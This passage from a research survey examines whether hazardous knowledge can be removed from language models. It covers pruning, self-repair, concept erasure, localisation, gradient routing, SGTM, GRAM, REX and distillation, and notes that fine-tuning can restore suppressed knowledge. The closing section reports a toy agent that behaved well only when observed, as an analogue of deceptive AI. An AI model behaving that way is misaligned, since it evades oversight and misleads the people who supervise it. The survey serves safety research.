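In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tried to delete the concept of a place name. They fine-tuned small language models to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked the neurons by how differently they responded to place names and other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of names a model finds with the share of its labels that are correct. In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million weights, F1 fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Two epochs of retraining raised it to 0.915, and eight raised it to 0.928.

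Lo and colleagues ranked the neurons again after retraining to see where the concept had reappeared. Before pruning, the last layer held 22 per cent of the neurons that responded strongly to place names, adjusted for the number of neurons in each layer. After retraining it held 9 per cent, and layer 4, in the middle of the network, held the most, at 20 per cent. In GPT-2 the concept spread more evenly over the layers. Some neurons combined the concept with an older one. For example, a neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT had responded strongly to "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After eight epochs it responded most strongly to "Maltese" and "Malaysian", but "Bronze" and "Egyptian" were still among its top five words. Lo and colleagues suggest that neurons take over a concept more readily if they already represent something similar, but warn that the relationship is unclear.

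The experiment shows that a network can rebuild a concept in different neurons, but it is much weaker evidence that the concept survived the pruning. The retraining data came from the same task and included thousands of labelled place names, so the model could have learned the concept from scratch. The original fine-tuning had taught the task in only three epochs. Deeb and Roger's test on separate facts avoids this problem.

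It is also doubtful that the ranking found the right neurons. As a check, Lo and colleagues pruned the same number of neurons at random from DistilGPT2, another small model. The table compares F1 after pruning by ranking and pruning at random.

| Neurons pruned from DistilGPT2 | Before pruning | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those ranked highest for place names | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
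| The same number at random | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

Random pruning halved the score, while targeted pruning lowered it by only 11 per cent. If the ranking had found the neurons that the model relied on most, targeted pruning should have done more damage. Like a probe, the ranking measures which neurons respond to a concept, not which ones the model uses. Lo and colleagues take the slower recovery after random pruning as a sign that fast recovery is specific to concept neurons, but the randomly pruned model also had much more to recover. They report no random comparison for DistilBERT, so its score may have fallen to 0.034 only because it lost half its neurons.

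### Repair without retraining

A network can also compensate for a cut immediately, with no change to its weights. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a seven-billion-weight model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

After the last layer, the model uses the running list to give every possible next token a score called a logit. McGrath and colleagues measured a layer's importance in two ways. The layer's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output for a different prompt and let the later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, because replacing a layer's output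 should also disrupt later layers that use it.

The later layers made up for the loss. After a cut to attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 added more to the correct answer. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less when an earlier layer had stopped raising it. In the middle of the network, the two effects together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

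The Chinchilla model showed this behaviour even though it was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected was the cause. Dropout switches off random units during training, so networks learn to work without any one of them. McGrath and colleagues suggest that ordinary training may sometimes damage components by accident and so have the same effect, although they call this conjecture.

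Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect on ordinary text and with smaller cuts, one attention head at a time. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the actual change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head used to add 0.5 to the logit and cutting it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was partial and very uneven. For the same head, the other components might make up for almost all of the loss on one token and hardly any on the next. On some tokens the correct logit even rose after the cut.

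Some of this repair is a by-product of arithmetic. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the final list of numbers by a factor S that is proportional to the length of that list as a vector. Cutting a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller factor S′ and everything that remains becomes larger. If no other component responds, the change in the logit is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

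Suppose that the correct token's logit is 15, the head added 0.5 to it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. The 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, a figure they treat as a rough guide. A few neurons in the late MLP layers account for much of the remaining repair. In Llama-7B, the most effective of a layer's 11,008 neurons offset 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases they examined. In the smaller model where they checked this, these neurons differed from prompt to prompt.

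Rushing and Nanda also offer a more speculative explanation, iterative inference, in which each layer may improve on a running guess at the next token. If a head that normally performs some step is missing, the signal that the step is needed remains, and a later head with the same ability responds to it. In one well-studied task, where a model completes a sentence with the right name, researchers had labelled some heads as backups because they acted only after other heads were removed. On other texts, those heads did the same job with nothing removed. However, some basic heads, such as those that continue repeated sequences, do not seem to have replacements.

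Because of self-repair, a small drop in performance after an ablation does not prove that the component was unimportant. It also does not prove that the model stores a fact twice, since two attention layers may both read the fact from an earlier layer, where it remains after either one is ablated.

### Erasing a direction

Another approach is to remove a concept from the activations regardless of which components put it there. If a unit vector v is the concept's direction, the simplest method subtracts the part of each activation vector h that lies along it:

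h′ = h − (h · v)v

For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), their dot product is 2, so h′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), and the dot product of h′ with v is 0. The same calculation gives zero for every input, so a probe that uses v no longer detects anything.

After one direction is removed, a new probe may still find the concept along another. Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out*. INLP trains a linear probe, removes its direction, and repeats the process on what is left until a new probe does no better than guessing. For a yes-or-no concept, each round removes one dimension, so twenty rounds remove twenty dimensions, along with any information about other concepts stored in them. INLP ensures that the removed directions carry no signal, but it infers that no other linear probe would succeed from the last probe's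 failure on the available data.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, gives a stronger guarantee in a single step. Belrose and colleagues (2023) base it on a theorem about averages. If the average activation vector is the same with and without a concept, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the activations, and if the averages differ, some probe can. (The loss here is the kind normally used to train such probes.) LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. For a yes-or-no concept the formula is

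h′ = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)] δ

where δ is the difference between the two averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary together. The expression in square brackets is a single number, so LEACE moves each vector only along δ. To check the result, compare the two averages before and after. They start δ apart. The bracket is larger by exactly 1 for the average with the concept than for the one without, so LEACE subtracts one more δ from it and the difference disappears.

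The guarantee covers all linear probes but not the nonlinear calculations that a network performs. Suppose a reading is always 0 when a concept is absent, and is −1 or 1 equally often when it is present. The average is 0 in both cases, so LEACE changes nothing. But the absolute value of the reading still shows whether the concept is present, and an MLP layer can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). So later layers might keep using a concept that every linear probe misses.

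These projections also leave intact the weights that produced the concept, and a later layer may recompute it from the rest of the text. Anyone with the model's weights can run the model without the projection, and if the developers have built the projection into the weights, further training can undo it. INLP and LEACE are useful for testing whether a model relies on a linear signal, but they do not show that the model has lost a concept.

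### Tracing facts to layers

To delete a fact from the weights, researchers first need to know which weights store it. The best-known method for finding them is causal tracing, which *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) introduced. It uses three runs of the model. In the first, the model completes a prompt such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and the researchers record its activations. In the second, they add random noise to the representation of the name, so that the model can no longer answer. In the third, they keep the noise but restore the original activations at one place. If the probability of "baseball" was 0.60 in the first run, 0.05 in the second and 0.38 in the third, restoring that place recovered 60 per cent of the lost probability. The method locates the fact at the places where restoring the activations recovers the most.

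Tracing pointed to MLP layers in the first half of the network, and Meng and colleagues built an editing method that rewrites a matrix in one of them. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase and colleagues, 2023) found that how strongly tracing points to a layer does not predict how well editing that layer works. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) concluded that no particular set of weights has to change for unlearning to succeed. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) summarises both results as showing no causal link between targeting the located parameters and success.

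An edit can change a model's answer without changing the stored fact. Suppose that layer 5 looks up Wagner's sport and adds a vector for "baseball" to the residual stream, and the model gives its answer at layer 30. An edit to layer 15 could add a vector for "golf" that outweighs the original one, and the model would then say "golf" even though layer 5 still supplied "baseball". This may be good enough for someone who wants to change an answer, but someone who wants to delete hazardous knowledge stored this way would need to change layer 5.

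Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that location does matter, but that methods like causal tracing use the wrong criterion to find it. These methods, which they call output tracing, rank components by their effect on the final answer. According to earlier research on factual recall, a model first enriches its representation of a name with facts about the person, and later extracts the fact needed to answer the question. Many facts share the components that do the extraction. Output tracing tends to pick out these components, and editing them leaves the fact available to anyone who finds another way to extract it.

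Guo and colleagues therefore targeted the lookup stage. Using a dataset of 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football, they trained probes at different layers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations. They treated the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest as the ones that look up the sport. They then trained three models with seven to nine billion weights to give a false answer, each time updating only the components selected by one method. They updated the same number of weights for lookup, output tracing and random selection. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions about the edited facts. They also retrained the models on half of those facts and tested them on the other half, much as Deeb and Roger did.

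Edits to the lookup layers held up better in both tests. Edits guided by output tracing often did no better than updating the whole model, which is consistent with Hase and colleagues' findings. The success of the lookup-layer edits depends on knowing a lot about the mechanism in advance. The probes worked because every answer was one of three sports. For more varied facts, Guo and colleagues had to find the lookup layers through separate manual analysis. Hazardous knowledge often consists of procedures and connected explanations, and it may not pass through such a well-defined lookup stage.

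### Locations that move during training

Even a correct location may not stay correct. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned two models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, and repeatedly measured which parts each task depended on. They looked for circuits, where a circuit is a small set of components and connections that reproduces a model's behaviour on a task. To measure how far a circuit had moved, they added up the changes in all its connections:

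circuit distance = Σ |I_after − I_before|

Here, I is the effect that intervening on one connection has on the output. The circuits moved substantially during fine-tuning, even for a gendered-pronoun task on which the model already scored over 85 per cent. Attention components moved more than MLP components.

Chen and colleagues relate this to earlier research that associates attention layers with skills, such as copying a repeated sequence, and MLP layers with factual knowledge. They argue that the knowledge in MLP layers is harder to move because those layers also contain many more weights. Their measurements fit this explanation but do not separate the effect of the number of weights from the effect of the kind of task.

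They then tested whether a circuit located before training is a good guide to which components should change. In the main experiment, they let fine-tuning update only the 800 components in the located circuit or 800 chosen at random, with the same balance of attention and MLP components. Both restrictions gave better results than updating the whole model, but the located components had no substantial advantage over the random ones. The benefit seems to have come from changing fewer weights.

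They repeated the comparison for unlearning with two targets: the biology questions in WMDP, which mainly test knowledge, and continuing repeated sequences, which is mainly a skill. In the table, forgetting is 1 minus accuracy on the target, and retention is accuracy on a separate set of general science questions.

| Components updated | WMDP biology: forgetting / retention | Repeated sequences: forgetting / retention |
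|---|---|---|
| All | 0.685 / 0.467 | 0.873 / 0.324 |
| Random selection | 0.716 / 0.441 | 0.952 / 0.359 |
| Located circuit | 0.736 / 0.457 | 0.955 / 0.367 |

Localisation beat random selection by two percentage points for biology and by almost nothing for the skill. When all components could change, the circuit also moved a shorter distance for biology (0.84 for attention and 0.57 for MLP layers) than for the skill (1.25 and 0.89). Chen and colleagues conclude that localisation has seemed to work because researchers have mostly tested it on factual knowledge, which moves the least.

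The advantage for biology is small, and all three methods were already close to the limit, since guessing on WMDP would give a forgetting score of 0.75. The scores also do not measure whether the knowledge returns after retraining. Because the distance depends on how the output responds to interventions, some of the apparent movement could be a change in self-repair, that is, in which components compensate for others.

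In another experiment, on arithmetic, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model and then located the circuit. They went back to the original model and updated only that circuit, which worked better than updating the circuit found before training. A location can therefore be useful if it is where the skill will be after training, but in this experiment they had to run the training once to find it.

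### Planting knowledge in known weights

All of these comparisons are limited because nobody knows where a model's knowledge really is. Researchers can check one localisation method against another, but both may be wrong even if they agree. Boglioni and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the weights first and then training only those weights on new facts.

The facts were personal details of 1,200 invented people. Boglioni and colleagues divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5 per cent of the weights, scattered through most of the network. They then trained two open models further, one with a billion weights and one with seven billion. When a training text concerned someone in a group, they set the gradient to zero everywhere except in that group's weights. Ordinary text, which they mixed in to preserve the models' general abilities, could change every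 weight. They also tried shares of 1 and 2 per cent, but the models did not memorise enough of the details.

Three groups formed the forget set and the other three formed the retain set. The tests covered email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. For each kind of detail, Boglioni and colleagues selected 200 people whose details the model had memorised and divided them equally between the two sets.

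To score an unlearning method, they rated every weight by how much the method had changed it. They then calculated the AUROC, counting weights from the forget groups as positive cases and all others as negative, so 0.5 means that the method changed both kinds alike. The size of a change can be misleading, so they also used other ratings. One of them measures whether unlearning reversed the original change:

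reversal = −(Δ_planting · Δ_unlearning)

If planting raised a weight by 0.03 and unlearning lowered it by 0.02, the rating is 0.0006. If unlearning instead raised the weight by another 0.02, the rating is −0.0006. Another rating compares a method's changes with those it makes in a model without planted facts. Each method's score is its highest AUROC across the applicable ratings.

Boglioni and colleagues tested three existing methods. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that does not need the original model's probabilities. AlphaEdit rewrites matrices in layers that earlier tracing work had identified, and MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts of the network to update. For comparison, they added OracleGrad, which applies gradient difference but changes only the weights where they had planted the forget set. The table gives the results for email addresses in the smaller model.

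| Method | Localisation precision (AUROC) | Forget-set tokens still correct | Retain-set tokens still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% |

SimNPO removed most of the addresses from the model's answers but hardly distinguished the weights that stored them from the rest. The scores were almost the same for the other details and for the larger model, and none of the three existing methods scored above 0.516. OracleGrad's high score is expected, since Boglioni and colleagues gave it the right weights to act on. The method is useful for showing what an existing loss can do when it acts on those weights. In the larger model, SimNPO lowered scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad lowered them by at most 1.5.

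Boglioni and colleagues then tested whether the unlearned details could resurface. They fine-tuned each unlearned model to answer questions about other invented people, whose details it had memorised and never unlearned. They then questioned it about the 100 people in the forget set, making 200 attempts, and counted how many people's details it revealed at least once. AlphaEdit and MemFlex left a large share of the forget set's email addresses recoverable. SimNPO leaked fewer, and OracleGrad leaked the fewest.

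The pattern did not hold for every kind of detail. For phone and licence numbers, SimNPO did as well as OracleGrad on the test, despite a precision close to 0.5. MemFlex, which performed poorly elsewhere, leaked no phone numbers from the larger model. Changing the right weights was therefore not necessary to pass this test. The test is also milder than Deeb and Roger's retraining. If Boglioni and colleagues followed their original fine-tuning procedure exactly, the test changed only the last two layers, which contained none of the planted details. A stronger attack on the earlier layers might have recovered more details after either method.

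Another weakness of the comparison between SimNPO and OracleGrad is that the methods differ in their loss as well as in the weights they can change. Running gradient difference on all the weights would have isolated the effect of location. Even so, the results for email addresses are good evidence that a simple method can precisely delete knowledge when someone supplies its location.

Boglioni and colleagues put the planted details in a small set of weights. They acknowledge that ordinary training may not store memories so locally, in which case there would be no location to supply. For sensitive data, they suggest that developers confine what a model memorises to specific parameters or modules during training, so that nobody has to search for it afterwards.

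## Can training confine hazardous knowledge to parts that can be removed?

Developers can reserve some neurons for hazardous knowledge, train the model so that hazardous text changes only those neurons, and delete them at the end. If this works, the remaining weights should resemble those of a model that was never trained on that text. However, developers have to recognise hazardous text during training, and they will miss some of it.

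### Choosing which weights learn from a text

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a way to do this. Training computes gradients backwards, from the output towards the input, and each unit v receives a contribution from every later unit u that uses its output. Gradient routing multiplies each contribution by a factor α, which can differ from one training text to the next:

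g(v) = Σ α(v,u) · g(u) · ∂u/∂v

Here g(v) is the gradient of the loss at v, and ∂u/∂v is how much u changes when v changes. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If an α is 0, it blocks the gradient, so the weights behind it learn nothing from that text by that route. The model still uses all its units to make predictions, because the factors affect only the gradients.

In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million weights on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of the fifth that mention trees or forests. Using a method called gradient routing, they added neurons to some layers, let selected words in the tree stories change mainly those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. They then repaired the damage with a little fine-tuning on the other stories. When every tree story was labelled, filtering those stories out of the training data protected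 best against retraining. When only some were labelled, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, although the model also became worse at the other stories.

In a larger model of 700 million weights, the researchers routed 20 words such as "virus" and "genome" to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology text, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The loss on biology showed the larger increase only after they had repaired the model on web text and then retrained it on two biology documents. It was then 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above on web text. This is some evidence of localisation, but retraining on two documents is a very weak attempt to recover the deleted knowledge.

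Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, identified two problems with this version of the method. Blocking the gradient at a neuron changes the signal that reaches earlier layers, which disrupts their training. The weights that carry the neuron's output onwards can also still change, so some hazardous knowledge ends up outside the reserved part. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), computes every gradient as usual and discards the unwanted ones before updating the weights. It reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every block and treats three kinds of text differently.

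| Training text | Forward pass (making the prediction) | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | Uses the whole network | Only the reserved weights |
| Labelled harmless | Treats the reserved weights as zero | Only the other weights |
| Unlabelled | Uses the whole network | All weights |

When the model processes a labelled sentence about viruses, for example, the whole network predicts the next word, but training updates only the reserved weights. When it processes a sentence labelled harmless, the rest of the network predicts without the reserved weights, which prepares it for their removal. After training, developers permanently set the reserved weights to zero.

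### Where unlabelled hazardous text ends up

Unlabelled text can change every weight, so any hazardous knowledge in it could spread through the network. In these experiments, much of it ended up in the reserved weights instead, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They propose that the labelled examples first create features in the reserved weights that are useful for the whole topic. These features then help predict unlabelled text on the same topic. Since the model's errors on that text are smaller, the other weights learn less from it.

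In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single number in a model's residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and updates. After training, the words most closely aligned with that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", so it had taken in related concepts that they had not routed there.

Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in small models that learned from children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled and calculated how much the model learned from them outside the reserved weights:

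leakage = (Spanish tokens that would give an ordinary model the same loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM training data)

In one run, the model with 64 million weights was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After its removable part was deleted, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage is the ratio of the second token count to the first, here about 0.007. Data filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because an ordinary model learns in full from whatever the filter misses. For the largest model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40 per cent of the Spanish was unlabelled. Larger models had lower leakage across the tested range of 8 million to 64 million weights.

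Shilov and colleagues compared the gradients from Spanish and English text without masking any of them. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish text changed the reserved part much more than English text did, as absorption predicts. But the other weights received almost as strong an update from Spanish as from English. Gradient size therefore cannot fully explain the low leakage, and Shilov and colleagues suspect that gradient direction matters too. Two languages are also easier to tell apart than hazardous and harmless biology.

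### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. In each block, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Wikipedia's classifier labelled the articles by topic, and biology made up 3.7 per cent of the text. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles (the weak filter) and another without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science (the strict filter).

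They then fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on everything. A model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations, needed 13 million tokens of biology. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and the strictly filtered and SGTM models each needed 92 million, about two-thirds of the roughly 137 million in the original training data. The filtered models had never been trained on the biology articles, and the SGTM model learned biology no faster than they did, which is good evidence that it retained little usable biology.

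Shilov and colleagues measured how much SGTM reduced performance by calculating how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. On general topics, an ordinary model could match SGTM with about 6 per cent less compute (the paper also gives 5 per cent). For medicine, chemistry and environmental science, the reduction was 38 per cent for SGTM, compared with 7 per cent for the weak filter and 67 per cent for the strict one. In the experiment with two languages, SGTM's loss on English was about the same as a filtered model's after 80 per cent of its training.

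Even before deletion, the SGTM model was poor at biology, as if it had trained with 85 per cent less compute. The small reserved part apparently could not learn the subject well, so deletion accounts for only part of the model's weakness in biology. A looser version, with more reserved neurons and some shared weights, performed as if it had trained with 30 per cent less compute before deletion and 88 per cent less after it. This version is more useful to a developer who wants to offer the complete model to biosecurity researchers and the reduced one to everyone else.

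Shilov and colleagues describe these models as orders of magnitude smaller than frontier systems. Even an open model with 35 billion weights is about 140 times as large as the Wikipedia model. The leakage measurements only cover models with up to 64 million weights, so the claim that leakage keeps falling in larger models is an extrapolation.

### Separate modules for separate hazards

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several subjects and larger models. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each hazardous subject to every MLP layer. Text on a hazardous subject always trains that subject's module, and also trains the shared core with a probability that the developers choose. During training on general text, GRAM sometimes switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without it.

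Roland and colleagues trained a GRAM model with 800 million weights and four removable modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In their tests, removing modules gave much the same results as training separate models on filtered data. Training five filtered models takes five times as much compute, while a single GRAM model can cover any of the 16 combinations of the four subjects, because each module can be kept or removed.

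The compute ratio measures a model's performance as the fraction of an ordinary model's training that the ordinary model needs to reach the same loss. A low ratio on a removed subject means the model predicts it badly, but even a model that has never seen the subject scores well above zero, because general knowledge of language helps. When only half of the training data had labels, the ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. GRAM's advantage over filtering appeared again in a larger model and with real scientific text, as would be expected from absorption.

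With complete labels, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and both methods removed more of the unwanted subjects as the models grew. Roland and colleagues ran the largest sizes only once. They attacked every model with the same half a million tokens of text, which is a smaller share of the training data for a larger model. They don't know how the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant would affect the modules.

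### Moving knowledge in a finished model

SGTM and GRAM require training from scratch, so they can't help a developer whose model already holds hazardous knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a method, REX, for moving that knowledge after pretraining. REX works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The models in the study have 128 or 256 experts per layer and use eight for each token.

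REX finds the eight experts in each layer that the router selects more often for hazardous text than for general text. It adds copies of them to the layer and weakens the originals. Further training updates the copies only on hazardous text and the originals only on general text. Additional loss terms train the router to send hazardous tokens to the copies and other tokens elsewhere. Developers then remove the copies and apply RMU to the remaining model, because the original experts and the attention layers still contain some of the hazardous knowledge.

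Jin and colleagues tested REX on three open models, including Qwen3.5 with 35 billion weights and Gemma 4 with 26 billion. The table gives the models' accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP, where guessing would score 25 per cent. The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of general instruction data from which Jin and colleagues had removed the life-science material.

| Treatment | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
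|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Copies removed, no RMU | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Copies removed, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Copies removed, then RMU, then fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| Fine-tuning with the copies in place, copies removed last | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

Removing the copies took away something specific, since Intern-S2's accuracy hardly changed when Jin and colleagues removed the same number of random experts instead. But all three models still scored far above chance until RMU brought them down to about 30 per cent. Harmless fine-tuning then returned Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 almost exactly to the accuracy they had before RMU. The simplest reading is that fine-tuning undid RMU's suppression but did not restore what was lost with the copies. Gemma 4 recovered less, so the close match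 in the other two models may be partly a coincidence.

The last row of the table shows the best results after fine-tuning. In that procedure, developers put the copies back after applying RMU, fine-tune the complete model and remove the copies just before release. Biology-related updates then go mainly into experts that the public never receives. This is useful to a developer, but someone who downloads the model has no copies to put back. The fourth row is closer to that person's situation. Accuracy there rose to between 56 and 65 per cent, even though the training data contained no biology. An attacker would probably use biology text, which would be a harder test.

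The results were better for cybersecurity, where the fourth row's procedure left accuracy after fine-tuning at about 36 per cent on all three models, compared with 51 to 59 per cent originally. REX therefore does better than RMU alone, but the biology results show that most of the knowledge stayed outside the removable experts. By the time developers try to confine knowledge in a trained model, it has already spread, a problem that SGTM avoids.

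### Two routes that need no location

Filtering hazardous documents out of the training data avoids having to locate the knowledge in the network later, but it depends on a classifier. According to Shilov and colleagues, the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) catches 98 per cent of hazardous documents (its recall), but only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are hazardous (its precision). Using it meant discarding more than 8 per cent of the training data, and the model would still be trained on the hazardous documents it missed.

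It is unclear whether those missed documents matter more in larger models. Shilov and colleagues cite work on data poisoning in which a roughly constant number of malicious documents could influence models of any size. If the same is true of hazardous knowledge, larger models need more accurate filters. Roland and colleagues found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but their scaling experiments assumed that every label was correct. SGTM and GRAM have the clearest advantage over filtering when labels are missing or incorrect. With complete and accurate labels, filtering is simpler and removes about as much hazardous knowledge.

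Distillation starts from a model that already has the knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested whether training a model to behave as if it lacked the knowledge is enough to remove it. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another, the oracle, on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's output probabilities until the two hardly differed. When they retrained both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A new model that started from random weights and imitated the same oracle learned Korean at about the oracle's speed. All three models had nearly identical outputs before the Korean retraining, so the difference must have come from what the bilingual model's weights still contained.

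In practice nobody has an oracle, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. They suppressed Korean with gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt, which makes the model's predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible. They then trained a new, randomly initialized model to imitate the unlearned one. The new models relearned Korean much more slowly than their teachers, and some relearned it nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The results were similar when they removed multiplication and division from models that could also add and subtract, although RMU produced a poor teacher because it had damaged the skills they wanted to keep.

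This extends what Kodama and colleagues found in their two-layer networks, where distillation was the only method that left nothing for other training to restore. An imitator learns only from the teacher's outputs, and if those no longer express the unwanted ability, it has little opportunity to acquire it. The price is training another model. To reduce it, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model instead of starting again:

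θ_new = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

θ stands for the weights, N is random noise, and α and β are constants that set the amount of damage. If α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to 0.2 and gains a small random amount. The damaged model then learns to imitate the unlearned one. With more damage, relearning is slower but repair takes more compute. At the strongest settings, UNDO was as robust as retraining on filtered data and used 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data, whereas filtering requires classifying all of it.

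The evidence is weaker for hazardous knowledge in a normal pretrained model. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a model with two billion weights, and tested it on WMDP. Relearning slowed down, but general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, fell by 4.88 per cent on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between slowing relearning and keeping general knowledge. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little repair, since they used text equal to only 0.015 per cent of the original training data. Developers with more compute could check this. Many already distil large models into cheaper ones, so unlearning the large model first would add little to their costs.

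### What confinement cannot separate

All of these methods require somebody to identify the hazard first. Absorption makes incomplete labels less of a problem, but it still needs some labelled examples. If nobody recognises a subject as dangerous until after training, no part of the network will have been set aside for it. Developers could then use REX or distillation, but they would have to train again to use SGTM or GRAM.

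Even with good labels, hazardous and useful knowledge overlap. After REX, the ten biology and health subjects in MMLU accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the fall in the models' general scores, but they make up only 15 per cent of the questions. On Intern-S2, accuracy in those subjects was 68 per cent after REX and 86 per cent when Jin and colleagues used RMU alone. SGTM's 38 per cent penalty in subjects close to biology shows the same pattern. Cloud and colleagues argue that routing could in principle remove a narrower set of abilities than filtering can, but they accept that some harm may be unavoidable where a dangerous ability depends on the same knowledge as a useful one.

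A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, for example by pasting in a virology paper, which the model can still read and reason about with its remaining abilities. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be as vulnerable to this as data filtering, and recommend using it alongside other safeguards. Removal is most useful against people who lack the information or would not know what to look for.

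### Could training confine a disposition?

Deception is a tendency in how a model uses its knowledge, so there is no set of documents to route. Cloud and colleagues ran the closest experiment, a small one using reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does. An agent moved around a 25-square grid containing a diamond and a ghost, and an episode ended when it reached either one. The trainers wanted it to go to the diamond. In most episodes they could not see which it had reached, but the agent could tell whether they would see.

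Ordinary training penalised the agent when the trainers saw it reach a ghost and otherwise rewarded it for reaching a square. The agent learned to avoid ghosts when the trainers could see it and to go to nearby ghosts when the trainers could not see it. One of the main worries about deceptive AI systems is that they will behave well only when observed, as this agent did.

Cloud and colleagues used gradient routing to train an agent with two experts, one for diamonds and one for ghosts, and a gate that mixed their outputs. When the trainers saw the agent reach a diamond or a ghost, only the expert for that object learned from the episode. The whole network learned from episodes they could not see. After training, they switched off the ghost expert, and the agent went to diamonds even when nobody could see the result. With oversight of 5 per cent of the squares, it did about as well as agents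 trained by the other methods with six times as much oversight.

The experiment suggests that a few labelled examples can be enough to separate two behaviours, even in situations without labels. But going to a diamond and going to a ghost are easy to tell apart, and either expert can direct the agent alone. Cloud and colleagues call the setting simplistic and note that a system will not always behave coherently after losing a part. Lying requires much the same knowledge of the facts and the listener as answering honestly, so it is unclear what a "deception expert" would contain that an honest model could do without.

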